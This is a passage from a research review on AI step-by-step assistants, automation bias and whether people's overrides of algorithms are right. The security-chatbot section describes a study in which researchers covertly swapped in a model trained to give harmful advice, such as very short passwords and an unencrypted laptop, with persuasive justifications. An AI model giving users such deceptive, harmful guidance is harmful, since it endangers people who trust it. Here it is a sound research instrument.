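The collaborative version differed from the passive one in more than its tracker. It spoke unprompted about four times per session, including reminders to clean the steam wand and dump the coffee grounds. One of those reminders might have prevented the cleaning failure even if the user had said nothing. The experimenters also told people in this group that describing their actions would help the assistant.

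Reminders can be useful without two-way communication. *PrISM-Observer* (Arakawa, Yakura and Goel, 2024), which describes an earlier version of the system, timed reminders using only the watch's sensors. Ten people cooked an egg and a sausage with it, and the notifications about forgotten steps worked correctly on 22 of 25 occasions. Reminders may therefore account for much of the collaborative latte assistant's higher usability ratings. Its better tracking is harder to explain by reminders alone, because a reminder can improve the tracker's estimate only through the conversation that follows. To separate the effects, a study would need a third version that reminded people and asked questions but whose tracker ignored the answers.

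The watch's step tracking was also inaccurate. In a separate test, trackers trained on a single demonstration were 49.7% accurate for making a latte and only 14.0% accurate for wound care, where the steps are hard to tell apart by sound and movement. What a user says helps most when the sensors are this weak, so an assistant with a good camera would probably gain less from it.

A more serious limitation for anyone who wants to let operators correct an assistant is that nobody in the latte study gave a deliberately false report. The tracker would have accepted one, much as language models can defer to a user who is wrong. The nearest evidence comes from the language model's misreadings. It interpreted 92% of exchanges correctly, and later conversation usually corrected the estimate when it got one wrong. But the model is unlikely to repeat the same misreading, whereas a user who wrongly remembers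 closing a valve will probably repeat the claim.

### What happens when people stop talking

Reports can improve an estimate only if people keep making them. Arakawa and colleagues gave the collaborative assistant to six new beginners, who each made a latte four times within a week and succeeded every time. They asked fewer questions as they learned, and four stopped describing their actions. The other two kept doing so, partly because they enjoyed the company, and took slightly longer.

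Tracking accuracy stayed at about 75% for the two who kept talking and fell for the others. By the last session it was about 62%, well above the 45% of the passive version in the first experiment. Part of that difference probably came from practice. The tracker was trained on data from people who already knew the machine, so the timing it predicted matched the participants' more closely as they improved. These sessions had no comparison group, so the rest of the difference can't be credited to people's answers to the assistant's questions.

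This pattern could cause problems in a workplace, because an experienced operator who says less when she needs less help also gives the assistant less information for following her if she departs from routine. The assistant may only need to ask her an occasional question. Participants said one or two questions per session were acceptable even after they knew the job, and one found that a question brought their attention back to the job.

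Laboratory studies may also overstate how much people say. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* covers 30,000 conversations with a cooking and DIY assistant on Amazon's Alexa. Users' remarks averaged about three words, and the most common spoken request was for the next step. Requests that went beyond simple navigation made up 8.8% of interactions, compared with 47.5% in a set of crowdsourced conversations. An assistant that relies on users to volunteer explanations would get few from users like these.

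### Better tracking without the user's word

A system can also improve its state estimate without the operator's help. In *RegulAR* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people wearing headsets scrambled eggs in a microwave and made scented candles, doing one task with each of two assistants. Both assistants used the same model, the same written instructions and the same camera view, which the software checked every five seconds. One also kept a graph of which actions depended on which and showed it to the user. To provoke errors, the researchers left out some materials or supplied misleading ones, such as cocoa powder in place of pepper.

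The assistant with the graph identified the current action correctly 90% of the time, compared with 69% for the one without it. It also raised 5 false alarms about skipped steps, compared with 45. Without the graph, the assistant often treated a harmless change of order as a skipped step. In one case, it told a user to melt the wax first, although securing the wick first would have worked just as well.

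An assistant that loses track of the procedure can cause mistakes. The version without the graph repeatedly advised one participant to add milk that was already in the eggs, and the participant ended up with a mixture that was too thin. Another participant came to distrust the spoken guidance and relied on the written text.

The graph helped the software recognise 90% of completed actions, up from 46%, but wrong reports of completion rose from 2 to 18, which matters when instructions are contested. The sessions with the graph contained more completed actions to detect, 93 against 50, but that explains only part of the increase. The error in the filter job was also a step wrongly marked as done. The graph tends to preserve this kind of error because the software doesn't reopen a completed action unless it later detects an error that invalidates it.

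Showing the graph gives the user a chance to spot such a mistake. Users can also ask questions, which the system answers from the graph and recent video. But Ye and colleagues don't describe any way for a user's objection to change the graph. They also acknowledge that their evidence is stronger on how well supported people felt than on how well they recovered from errors. Participants gave higher ratings to their understanding of the task and the support for recovering from errors when they had the graph, but their ratings of how useful or disruptive the guidance was did not differ significantly.

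### Who decides that a step is finished?

*Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models could tell when a user had finished a step without being told. "I'm done" is perhaps the simplest state report an operator can make, but people working with a human instructor rarely need to make it, because the instructor sees when to continue. The researchers used recordings of people working with a headset assistant that waited for them to say a step was complete. They replayed 1,179 small steps to several models, which had to judge from the evidence so far when to move on.

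The models often moved on too early. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when it could choose how long to wait before checking again. In that setup, it advanced wrongly on 11.0% of steps and recovered about 32% of the time that perfect timing would have saved. When it received video of the step so far, it recovered 45% of that time but advanced wrongly on 47.9% of steps. GPT-5.4, working from still images, advanced wrongly on 20.4%. The rate was 18.7% for a crude rule that ignored the user and moved on ten seconds after an expert would have finished.

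Even at a rate of 11% per step, a 20-step procedure would have about a 90% chance of at least one premature instruction if errors were independent. In most cases the operator would only have to wait a moment, unless the assistant had also marked the step as done.

The person doing the work sometimes has evidence that the camera lacks. Andrist and colleagues had to establish when each step was complete, but the video didn't always show whether a screw was tight or mint was crushed enough. In those cases they trusted the worker and counted the step as finished when the worker stopped. Some workers, however, accidentally undid a correct step after completing it. The study left out slower reasoning models, and because it used recordings, it doesn't show how people would respond to premature instructions. The researchers suggest that an assistant could ask whether the worker is ready, which would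 take a second or two but let the assistant use the worker's own report.

### AI guidance compared with paper and with no help

*Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger apparent benefit, but its comparison can't isolate the effect of two-way communication. Twelve students made tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet. They did each task unaided, with written instructions, and with an assistant on a headset. The assistant could talk with the user, and it started a conversation when it detected a step out of order or when a step took too long.

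On first attempts, people succeeded 70% of the time with the assistant, 29% with paper and 20% unaided. But they took longer with the assistant, averaging 187 seconds against 144 with paper. The share of steps containing an error differed less, at 16% with the assistant and 18% with paper. If both sets of figures are right, the assistant may have helped mainly by preventing the few errors that make a task fail.

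Bellos and colleagues report no significance tests for these figures. The 28.57% rate for paper matches two successes in seven attempts or four in fourteen, so the groups were probably small. The assistant combined spoken delivery, live tracking and conversation, any of which could have produced the difference, and the study didn't test a version that watched but ignored what people said. Participants rated the relevance of the assistant's answers at only 2.67 out of 5, its lowest score, which is some reason not to assume that conversation produced most of the difference.

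### Sensor-corrected guidance can work well

Some AI assistants improve results without giving the operator a way to object to their guidance. Chiu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices*, randomly assigned 30 nurses, nurse practitioners and emergency medical technicians to perform an ultrasound scan with or without AI guidance. None had used ultrasound before. They had three minutes to capture a clear view of Morison's pouch, a space beside the liver where blood can collect after an injury. The software rated each image in real time and prompted the operator to hold the probe still when it was in the right position.

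Three experts judged 84% of the guided scans acceptable for clinical use, compared with 68% of the unguided ones. Guidance added about 14 seconds, mostly in the first few scans. Each operator scanned ten healthy volunteers, so the 300 scans provide less information than 300 scans by different operators would. Injured patients may also be harder to scan. Still, this study measured an improvement in the result of a physical task, which the latte study didn't establish.

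The ultrasound assistant had a much easier task than the latte assistant. It needed only the current image, so misjudging one image didn't affect how it judged the next. The latte assistant had to infer what the operator had already done from sound and movement, and one mistake could affect many later answers. What the operator says is more useful when the guidance depends on something the sensors missed and can no longer detect.

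A trial of bronchoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the airways, compared sensor-corrected guidance with a human tutor who could respond to the trainee. In *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Bronchoscopy is Superior to Human Expert Instruction*, Agbontaen, Cold and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 40 critical-care physicians to train for 30 minutes on a model lung, either with an expert tutor beside them or with software that labelled the airways on screen, mapped the ones they had visited and marked departures from the standard order in red. Physicians using the software could switch these features off, but they could not tell it when it had misidentified an airway.

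In a final test, the physicians who had trained with the software took a median of 264 seconds, compared with 341 for those who had trained with a tutor. Both groups visited a median of 16 of the 18 airway segments. The software was off during this test, so the trial measured what the physicians had learned and did not directly test guidance during a procedure.

The title's claim of superiority is also weaker than it looks. Before training, the software group was already faster, at about 34 seconds per segment against 52 for the tutor group. After training, the medians were 16.5 and 24.4 seconds, so both groups cut their time by slightly more than half. When Agbontaen and colleagues excluded three very slow participants from the tutor group, the difference in time per segment was only just significant (*p* = 0.049). A cautious reading is that half an hour with the software was about as useful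 as half an hour with an expert. That is still notable, because the software couldn't answer questions, although the tutors also differed from it in many other ways.

### From reporting a step to refusing an instruction

The latte study supports the claim that when sensors track a procedure poorly, letting the user's words change the stored state estimate makes that estimate more accurate and the assistant's answers more relevant. The evidence is one experiment with 20 people, but the mechanism is clear and the effect is large. The result seems likely to hold for other procedures in which the operator knows what she has done but the sensors don't detect it.

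Refusing an instruction is different from reporting progress, so it needs different evidence. The latte-makers mostly told the assistant about their progress, which they had no reason to withhold or get wrong. A technician who thinks the assistant's torque figure is too low has to decide whether to trust herself or the assistant, which the latte-makers did not. Knowing which step she is on won't settle that.

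Users did refuse a few instructions. One person making a latte with the passive assistant asked how to clean and got instructions for the steam wand. The user said "Nah" and asked about washing the jar instead, a valid refusal that took one extra question. Users of the passive version typically noticed inappropriate answers and rephrased their questions, which may be why both groups rated the answers about equally reliable. People don't always catch such errors, though, as with the person who put too much milk in the eggs. The researchers didn't count the wrong instructions that people followed or the right ones that they rejected, so we can't use these studies to calculate the refusal rates in the gain formula.

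An experiment could measure those rates with mostly existing technology. Participants would follow an assistant through a procedure in which researchers had planted a few wrong instructions among many correct ones. Objections would change the later guidance for only one of two groups, but both would receive the same reminders and questions. The researchers would then count valid and false overrides and inspect the finished work. They would also need some participants to misremember a step or read a faulty gauge. Otherwise every report would be true, and an assistant that accepted all of them would score well.

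## Do people notice and refuse wrong instructions?

Psychologists gave people wrong guidance in experiments long before today's language models, mostly to study automated aids for pilots and plant operators. They call acting on a wrong recommendation a commission error. This is the form of automation bias that matters most for an operator following instructions. The share of people who avoid the error is an estimate of *h*, the gain formula's term for the chance that an operator refuses a wrong instruction.

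### How often do people follow wrong guidance?

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran several such experiments with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system runs by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor fails. An automated aid then diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which appears for ten seconds. At the end of the session, the aid gives a wrong diagnosis.

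Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 23 engineering students with a diagnostic aid that listed repair actions for them to carry out. The aid was older automation and all the work was on a screen, but the task resembled a guided procedure. The aid diagnosed 11 faults correctly and failed to announce two others. It then gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students started the wrong repair.

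Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, found a much lower rate, with only 11 of 88 students confirming the false diagnosis. Their aid carried out the repair itself once the operator confirmed the diagnosis, so each choice was closer to a one-off decision. The experiments differed in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Reichenbach and colleagues accepted only students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults without the aid. In the groups whose checking they tracked over time, students looked at more than 90% of the relevant readings, compared with about 60% in the earlier experiment. The experimenters in both studies had warned all participants that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it.

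Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that aids of this kind improved performance compared with manual control, so these errors don't mean people would have done better alone.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead each of the 26 volunteers in their main experiment to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly, entering the wrong room and circling twice (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the signposted doorway the volunteers had entered through. All 26 followed it, including the half it had guided badly.

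That result is weaker evidence of blind trust than it sounds. The robot was pointing to an exit, so the volunteers had no clear sign that it was wrong. They may also have guessed that the fire wasn't real, wanted to be polite, or thought the experiment required them to follow, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* A small follow-up provides stronger evidence, because the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

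Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, ran a similar test with a language model. Fifteen people who weren't security professionals set up a Windows computer for working from home, with a chatbot as their only source of information. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a model they had trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Although the work was on a screen, the chatbot led people through ordered actions on a real operating system.

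Lit and colleagues give two counts of how often people followed the wrong advice. In the first, people used it to complete 16 of the 30 sabotaged tasks. In the second, eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it, which would make 20 tasks. Both counts are more than half. The written instructions probably raised the rate, because they told participants to base their decisions on the chatbot's advice. One participant said that being told to use the chatbot was a reason for trusting it.

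### Not looking, not seeing and not refusing

The 11 students who confirmed the false diagnosis in Berlin failed in different ways. Six hadn't opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened every reading but couldn't correctly recall what they had seen, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. The remaining student remembered all the contradictory evidence but couldn't clearly explain the decision to confirm.

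In the filter job, the technician could glance at the gauge before unscrewing the housing and not notice that the pressure is too high. Someone who saw the glance in a log could wrongly conclude that she had verified the instruction. Asking her to read the pressure aloud would be a better test, and it would give a two-way assistant a reading to compare with its state estimate.

In the chatbot experiment, some people also had doubts but complied anyway. One participant wrote that they had no experience configuring firewalls, so they followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Another distrusted the password advice because the chatbot gave no good reason for it, but still made a password from the names of an acquaintance and a pet. Most participants who distrusted the chatbot followed at least one set of bad advice.

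These participants already suspected that the advice might be wrong, so a warning would have added little. They needed to know what to do instead. A trust questionnaire would also be a poor guide to how such people act, because they can report low trust and still comply fully.

### What makes a wrong instruction easier to catch?

Domain knowledge has the most support. After each task, Lit and colleagues asked participants to rate how much they trusted the instructions. They classified each rating as trust or distrust, using participants' comments and actions to decide the ones in the middle. Two of the 30 ratings are missing from the results for the sabotaged chatbot.

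| Task | Wrong advice | Trusted it | Distrusted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antivirus | Run several programs at once | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall | Open two ports to incoming traffic | 3 | 3 |
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Encryption | Leave the work laptop unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Screen lock | Turn it off, or set the longest delay | 1 | 5 |

People didn't need technical training to see the danger of an unlocked screen. Few knew why two antivirus programs might interfere with each other, and an extra layer of defence sounded sensible. But the numbers are tiny, and Lit and colleagues inferred the role of knowledge from comments and conversations rather than testing how much each person knew.

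*Lost in Instructions* reports similar evidence from physical tasks, where 64% of the AI's responses to seven blind participants contained invented or wrong content. Participants completed one of 42 task attempts without human help. Skill with AI tools made no difference to accuracy, but a former carpenter got three of four steps right in one assembly task and all three steps right in another. He got none right with a timer and a clock, where his carpentry experience didn't help. His results suggest that knowledge of the particular job protects an operator, but one carpenter can't establish a rule, and the scoring was strict, since any error made all later steps count as wrong.

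Expertise does not fully protect people from following wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots in a simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire message. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the older research and concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners.

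People also catch errors more easily when they can see them in front of them, though the evidence comes more from observation than from controlled comparison. Volunteers questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Users of the security chatbot lost trust when they couldn't apply its directions to what was on the screen, but they didn't question subtler mistakes, some of which came from the chatbot that was meant to be good.

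Accurate directions can make bad advice more believable. One person disagreed with the sabotaged chatbot's advice to disable the screen lock, yet rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than in the previous task. Judging from the conversation log, the increase seems to have come solely from its accurate directions to the setting. An assistant for the filter job could similarly name every bolt on the housing correctly and then give the wrong torque. The technician can confirm the bolts by looking at them, and might take this as evidence that the torque, which she can't check, is also right.

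Reichenbach and colleagues tested the common claim that a long run of correct guidance makes people careless by giving students either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the false one. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the false diagnosis after the short run and 3 of 22 after the long one. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers had expected more students to follow the false diagnosis after the long run. Trust ratings rose as correct diagnoses accumulated, but the amount of checking didn't change significantly. The 20 diagnoses took only two hours, so the study can't rule out a decline in checking over months of work. The chatbot study can't show whether the length of the run matters, because everyone in it received three tasks of mostly good advice first.

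According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency about automation appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It is an inference from such findings that people whose hands are busy may be less likely to refuse a wrong instruction. In the Berlin simulation, participants could verify a reading with a mouse click, whereas a biologist in sterile gloves may have to put down a pipette and interrupt a timed step. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists about laboratory and field work. They describe a biochemist who hurries between incubators, centrifuges and sterile workspaces to keep cells alive. Such a person has little attention to spare for checking an assistant, but the interviews didn't test how people respond to wrong instructions.

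The role of time pressure is also inferred. The robot's developers suggested that it became an authority figure, which people were more likely to trust when rushed. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. This suggests that urgency increased trust, but those simulations also differed from the smoke-filled building in other ways.

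Fluent or confident wording probably makes errors harder to catch too, though the evidence is again indirect. Lit and colleagues trained the harmful chatbot to justify its advice, for example by claiming long passwords were outdated. Antivirus users often found its reasoning persuasive. But one person asked why the screen lock should be off and became suspicious when the chatbot gave no good reason. Nobody received the same wrong advice without the justification, so the study can't show how much the wording contributed.

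### Why people trust instructions in a headset

Augmented reality (AR) places instructions over the user's view of the work. Zhang, Yan and Suzuki (2025), in *From Following to Understanding*, had 16 novices make pour-over coffee and assemble an electronic circuit while reading instructions in an Apple Vision Pro headset. On a scale of 1 to 5, their trust in the instructions averaged 4.94 for coffee and 4.5 for the circuit. Two participants said they had never doubted the instructions until they failed the task.

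High trust was reasonable here, because the researchers hadn't planted any wrong instructions. The participants' explanations suggest why their trust might persist if an instruction were wrong. Thirteen of the 16 said that clear instructions led them to carry out steps automatically. One wondered how to connect components in series, but forgot the question when the next steps went smoothly. Another compared the headset to satellite navigation, which lets drivers focus on other things. Some participants waited for the water to boil before doing other steps, although they didn't need to.

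Zhang, Yan and Suzuki also point out that a headset can miss hazards that people can feel or smell. A wearer who assumes the overlay accounts for everything nearby may discount the evidence the assistant lacks. This is a plausible danger for sensor-corrected guidance, but their experiment didn't measure it.

### Practising with an aid that fails

The best-tested remedy is to let people experience a failure before they have to catch one. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, every student received a false diagnosis at the end of the session, and half also received one at the start. Of the 44 who had seen the earlier failure, 2 followed the final false diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Both groups had received a verbal warning, so the warning evidently did less than experiencing a failure.

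In the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure checked 97.4% of the relevant readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, without taking significantly longer. However, their trust fell sharply and recovered only after about 20 correct diagnoses.

The published results don't report how often students rejected correct diagnoses. Under the gain formula, if early failures raise *h* from about 0.80 to 0.95, 2% of instructions are wrong, and 80% of replacements work, the extra refusals rescue about 0.25% of steps. One additional false override for every 400 or so correct instructions would cancel that benefit if each ruined a step. The training could help much more where errors are more common or a mistaken refusal wastes only a minute.

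The practice also has to include the kind of failure people will later face. Bahner and colleagues trained some students with an aid that missed two of ten faults and gave the others only a warning. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of those with practice failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of those with only the warning. But when the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the two groups followed it about equally often. In an earlier experiment by the Berlin group, practice with false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but didn't make them monitor the system more between alarms.

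For a guided procedure, practising with missed warnings may therefore do little to prepare a technician for a wrong torque value. She would need to practise with wrong quantities, wrong equipment and steps falsely marked as done. This limit may also be one reason people who had seen the robot take a wrong turn still followed it to an exit. They may not have applied what they learned from its failure at one task to another. Unlike the Berlin students, they also had no instruments for checking its advice.

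Parasuraman and Manzey go further, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That fits the Berlin results if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students still made the error after seeing an earlier failure. But the reduction was so large that it would be too pessimistic to decide against training people on this basis.

### Questions, predictions and warnings of uncertainty

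Reflective prompts are a gentler remedy. In half of the tasks in the headset study, a short question appeared below some instructions three seconds after they were shown, asking, for example, whether the step was necessary or how it would affect the result. With these prompts, participants scored 0.66 standard deviations higher on a quiz about the task and opened about 54% of the available explanations, compared with 32% without them.

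The effect on the finished work is less certain. The reported success rates were 94.8% with prompts and 68.8% without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The higher figure must be wrong, because no number of successes among 16 people gives 94.8%. Most participants said the prompts neither burdened nor distracted them, but people who had prompts during the circuit task rated their own understanding lower. The researchers didn't measure completion time because participants were thinking aloud.

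Timing and tone affected whether people tolerated the questions. In an earlier design study with nine other people, Zhang, Yan and Suzuki asked users to pause or to assess their own understanding. Most found the pauses disruptive, and one called them "a bit bossy". Participants responded better to prompts tied to the current step and its outcome.

A question can make an operator curious without enabling her to detect an error. The explanations in the headset came from the same system as the instructions, and in a real assistant a faulty model might generate a persuasive explanation for its own mistake. The prompts would probably help more if they directed the operator to independent evidence, such as the gauge, the label on a bottle or a colleague. The experiment didn't include wrong instructions, so the prompts' effect on refusing them is an inference.

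Another approach is to ask the operator what she expects to do next before the assistant tells her. Her prediction can't be copied from the instruction, so a disagreement between the two would give her a reason to look again. Neither the Berlin experiments nor the headset and chatbot studies tested this. Asking would add time to each step where it was used, and a novice who didn't know what came next could only guess. It seems best suited to a few consequential steps that the operator has performed before.

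An operator who is warned only that the assistant can make mistakes doesn't know which instruction to doubt. A warning attached to a particular instruction might help her decide. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 instructions are wrong, and that the assistant marks as uncertain half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It would mark 59 instructions, of which 10, or about one in six, would be wrong. The operator could concentrate her checks on those 59, but 49 of the checks would be unnecessary, and the other 10 wrong instructions would be unmarked. If she treated unmarked instructions as safe, she might become less likely to catch those 10.

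Such marks are useful only if the assistant's confidence is lower when it is wrong. APEX already gives each likely next step a confidence score, but those scores may be just as high when the model mistakes an open valve for a closed one.

Instructions can also include a way for the operator to check that a step has worked. When participants in *Lost in Instructions* asked for help, the experimenter gave them one step at a time with a physical check, such as confirming that each slot held only one panel and that the panel didn't slope. Participants asked for clarification nearly 80% less often than with the AI. The experimenter's instructions were better in several ways at once, and they were correct, so this didn't test whether people catch errors. But a stated check gives even a beginner something to compare with the work, though it is less useful if the assistant gets both the step and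 the check wrong.

### Why novices are often least able to object

To refuse an instruction for a good reason, an operator needs some expectation of her own. The Berlin students had one because they had practised for about four hours without the aid. Those in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment had also passed a 45-minute test of finding and repairing faults by themselves. They knew that a low nitrogen flow pointed to a particular fault, so they could check the aid's diagnosis against the reading. A beginner might not have known what the same reading meant.

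Beginners usually use an assistant because they lack that preparation. Training every user to do the job unaided would remove much of the reason for using one. A shorter course could teach the few readings that reveal dangerous errors and let people practise with an assistant that makes those errors.

Some expert knowledge is hard to teach in any course. Hou and colleagues describe nuclear scientists who can feel through their tools whether a tiny fuel capsule is right or wrong. This feeling gives experts evidence that beginners lack and the camera doesn't capture.

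A beginner who does object may be rejecting good advice. The reliable version of the security chatbot told one participant that the firewall's default settings were fine for most users, and the participant found this advice unhelpful and distrusted it. The advice was right, but it seemed incomplete to someone who didn't know how firewalls worked.

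## When people override an algorithm, are they usually right?

In a laboratory, experimenters can plant a wrong instruction and count how many people refuse it. Companies and courts rarely know in advance which recommendations are wrong, so researchers who study them compare results with and without people's overrides. Most of these studies concern one-off decisions, such as what to charge for a coat or whether to require bail, rather than guided procedures. Their strength is that the participants were usually professionals doing their real jobs.

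### Overrides in retail

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* that merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts lowered profitability by 5.77% overall when they overrode a data-driven tool. Their overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining products.

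A plausible reason is that a new part has a short sales record, so a merchant may know things about it that aren't in its sales data. If a part has sold steadily for ten years, the record already contains most of what she knows.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. Zalando's software forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 discount levels, then picks the discount with the highest predicted profit. Category managers, each responsible for a small part of the range, can override that choice. Overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices and could only lower a price. Managers also had to set the same discount in every country, while the software could vary it by country.

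Zalando first tested the overrides that it expected to do worst. For each override, it compared the predicted profit margins at the manager's price and the software's price, then selected the half that compared least favourably. This left about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, the company blocked the managers' discounts on randomly chosen groups of these products without telling the managers.

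The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. The table shows how blocking them affected products for which managers had proposed a discount.

| Outcome | Blocking the worst-rated half | Blocking all overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

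The 237% is less dramatic than it looks. Under the managers' prices, losses on some of these products offset profits on others, so the percentage is probably measured against a small total.

The second experiment found no overall effect on profit, but the estimates for better-rated and worse-rated overrides went in opposite directions. Blocking the better-rated half lowered profit, so those overrides had been helping. Blocking the worse-rated half appeared to raise profit, as in the first experiment, but this time the difference wasn't statistically significant.

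Zalando's managers were not reliably right or wrong when they overrode the software, but the company could partly predict which they would be. This is surprising because the prediction used only the software's own forecasts and none of the managers' knowledge of fashion. Huelden and colleagues think that many of the bad overrides came from overconfidence and from using the same discount everywhere. Forecasts can be used to detect that kind of mistake without any knowledge of fashion.

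Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. Managers sometimes cut prices to clear excess stock, and the benefit of not having unsold coats in spring wouldn't appear in two weeks' profit, so the experiments may understate how good the overrides were. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

### A judge with a risk score

A judge's overrides are harder to assess because the judge's decision prevents some outcomes from being observed. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns whether the arrested person would have come back to court without it.

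Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoided this problem in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that scores people on their age and criminal history. The scores led to a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of 1,891 hearings.

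Suppose we count a decision as an error if the judge requires bail from someone who would have caused no trouble, or releases someone who then does. The error rate is

P(no trouble if released) − P(released, no trouble) + P(released, trouble)

Nobody can observe the first term, because it includes people who had to post bail. But random assignment makes it the same, on average, in hearings with and without the recommendation, so subtracting one error rate from the other cancels it out. The remaining terms come from court records.

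Showing the judge the PSA's recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy, but it did change some decisions. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of hearings when the judge couldn't see it and in 75.5% when the judge could. The judge still went against the recommendation in 232 of the 948 hearings where it was shown.

Most of those departures appear to have been valid overrides. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the PSA automatically would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made on two of the three outcomes (failing to appear in court and committing a new violent crime). With only two options, every departure either corrected an error or created one, so the judge's decisions could be more accurate than the recommendations only if more than half of the departures were right.

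However, this measure of accuracy favours leniency. In 162 of the 232 departures, the judge released someone for whom the PSA had recommended bail. Most people released before trial don't go on to commit a violent crime, so a lenient judge will tend to look more accurate than a strict formula. Someone who thinks one violent crime is worse than several unnecessary bail orders could reach a different conclusion. The result also comes from one judge and a simple formula, so it doesn't show that judges in general would outperform a better algorithm.

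### Social workers with a risk score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a more favourable result from child protection, where a risk score improved outcomes even though nobody had to follow it. In the US county studied, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss reports of suspected abuse or neglect. They have a few minutes per family to decide whether to send an investigator, and they send one in about 30% of cases.

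In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, teams could consult an algorithm for some families and not for others. The algorithm used past child-welfare records to score the risk, from 1 to 20, that a child would later be removed from home. Teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

Children in the group with the algorithm had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The share of families investigated didn't change, so the teams must have chosen better which families to investigate. They didn't simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills analysed the meeting notes and suggest that, with the score, workers didn't have to search through a family's history and could spend their time on information the algorithm didn't have, such as what the caller had just reported and whether the family's circumstances had changed.

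In addition, the score predicted which children were at high risk, while the workers had the slightly different task of deciding where a visit would do the most good. A child could have a high score because of events years ago and gain little from another investigation. A team that passed over that child's family would be overriding the score without disagreeing that the child was at high risk.

The trial shows that workers did better with a score and discretion than with discretion alone. It had no group in which workers had to obey the algorithm, because that would have been illegal and impractical, so the claim that workers also improved on the score relies on Grimon and Mills's estimates of what the algorithm would have done alone. Those estimates favour the workers, but they are less certain than the 21% result.

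### Using information the algorithm lacks

The social workers and the merchants with new products both seem to have done well because they had relevant information that the software didn't. But having more information isn't enough. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk scores in courts, describes Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study of 62 bail judges, in which only some of the judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations.

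To find out why, Angelova and colleagues went through case reports and collected details the algorithm hadn't used. Judges who outperformed the algorithm were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. Judges who underperformed it were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. Both groups had information the algorithm lacked, but they acted on different details. This explanation is only suggestive because the analysis covered just 62 judges.

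McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested what can happen when an algorithm's designers plan for such differences in knowledge. In their online experiment, 1,083 people played a hiring game with 25 imaginary applicants. An applicant's quality depended on the role they had applied for, which only the player saw, and on a personality type, which only the algorithm saw. Players also had a chart showing how the two combined. All the applicants for engineering were good, as were 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications.

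One version of the algorithm made the most accurate recommendation it could from personality type alone. Another left out the engineers, on the assumption that players would hire them anyway, and gave the best advice for the other two roles. The second version did better than the first when people made the decisions, though it couldn't have if employers had followed the recommendations automatically.

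| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Recommendations rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Most accurate on their own | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Designed for the roles where players were unsure | 81.6% | 25.6% |

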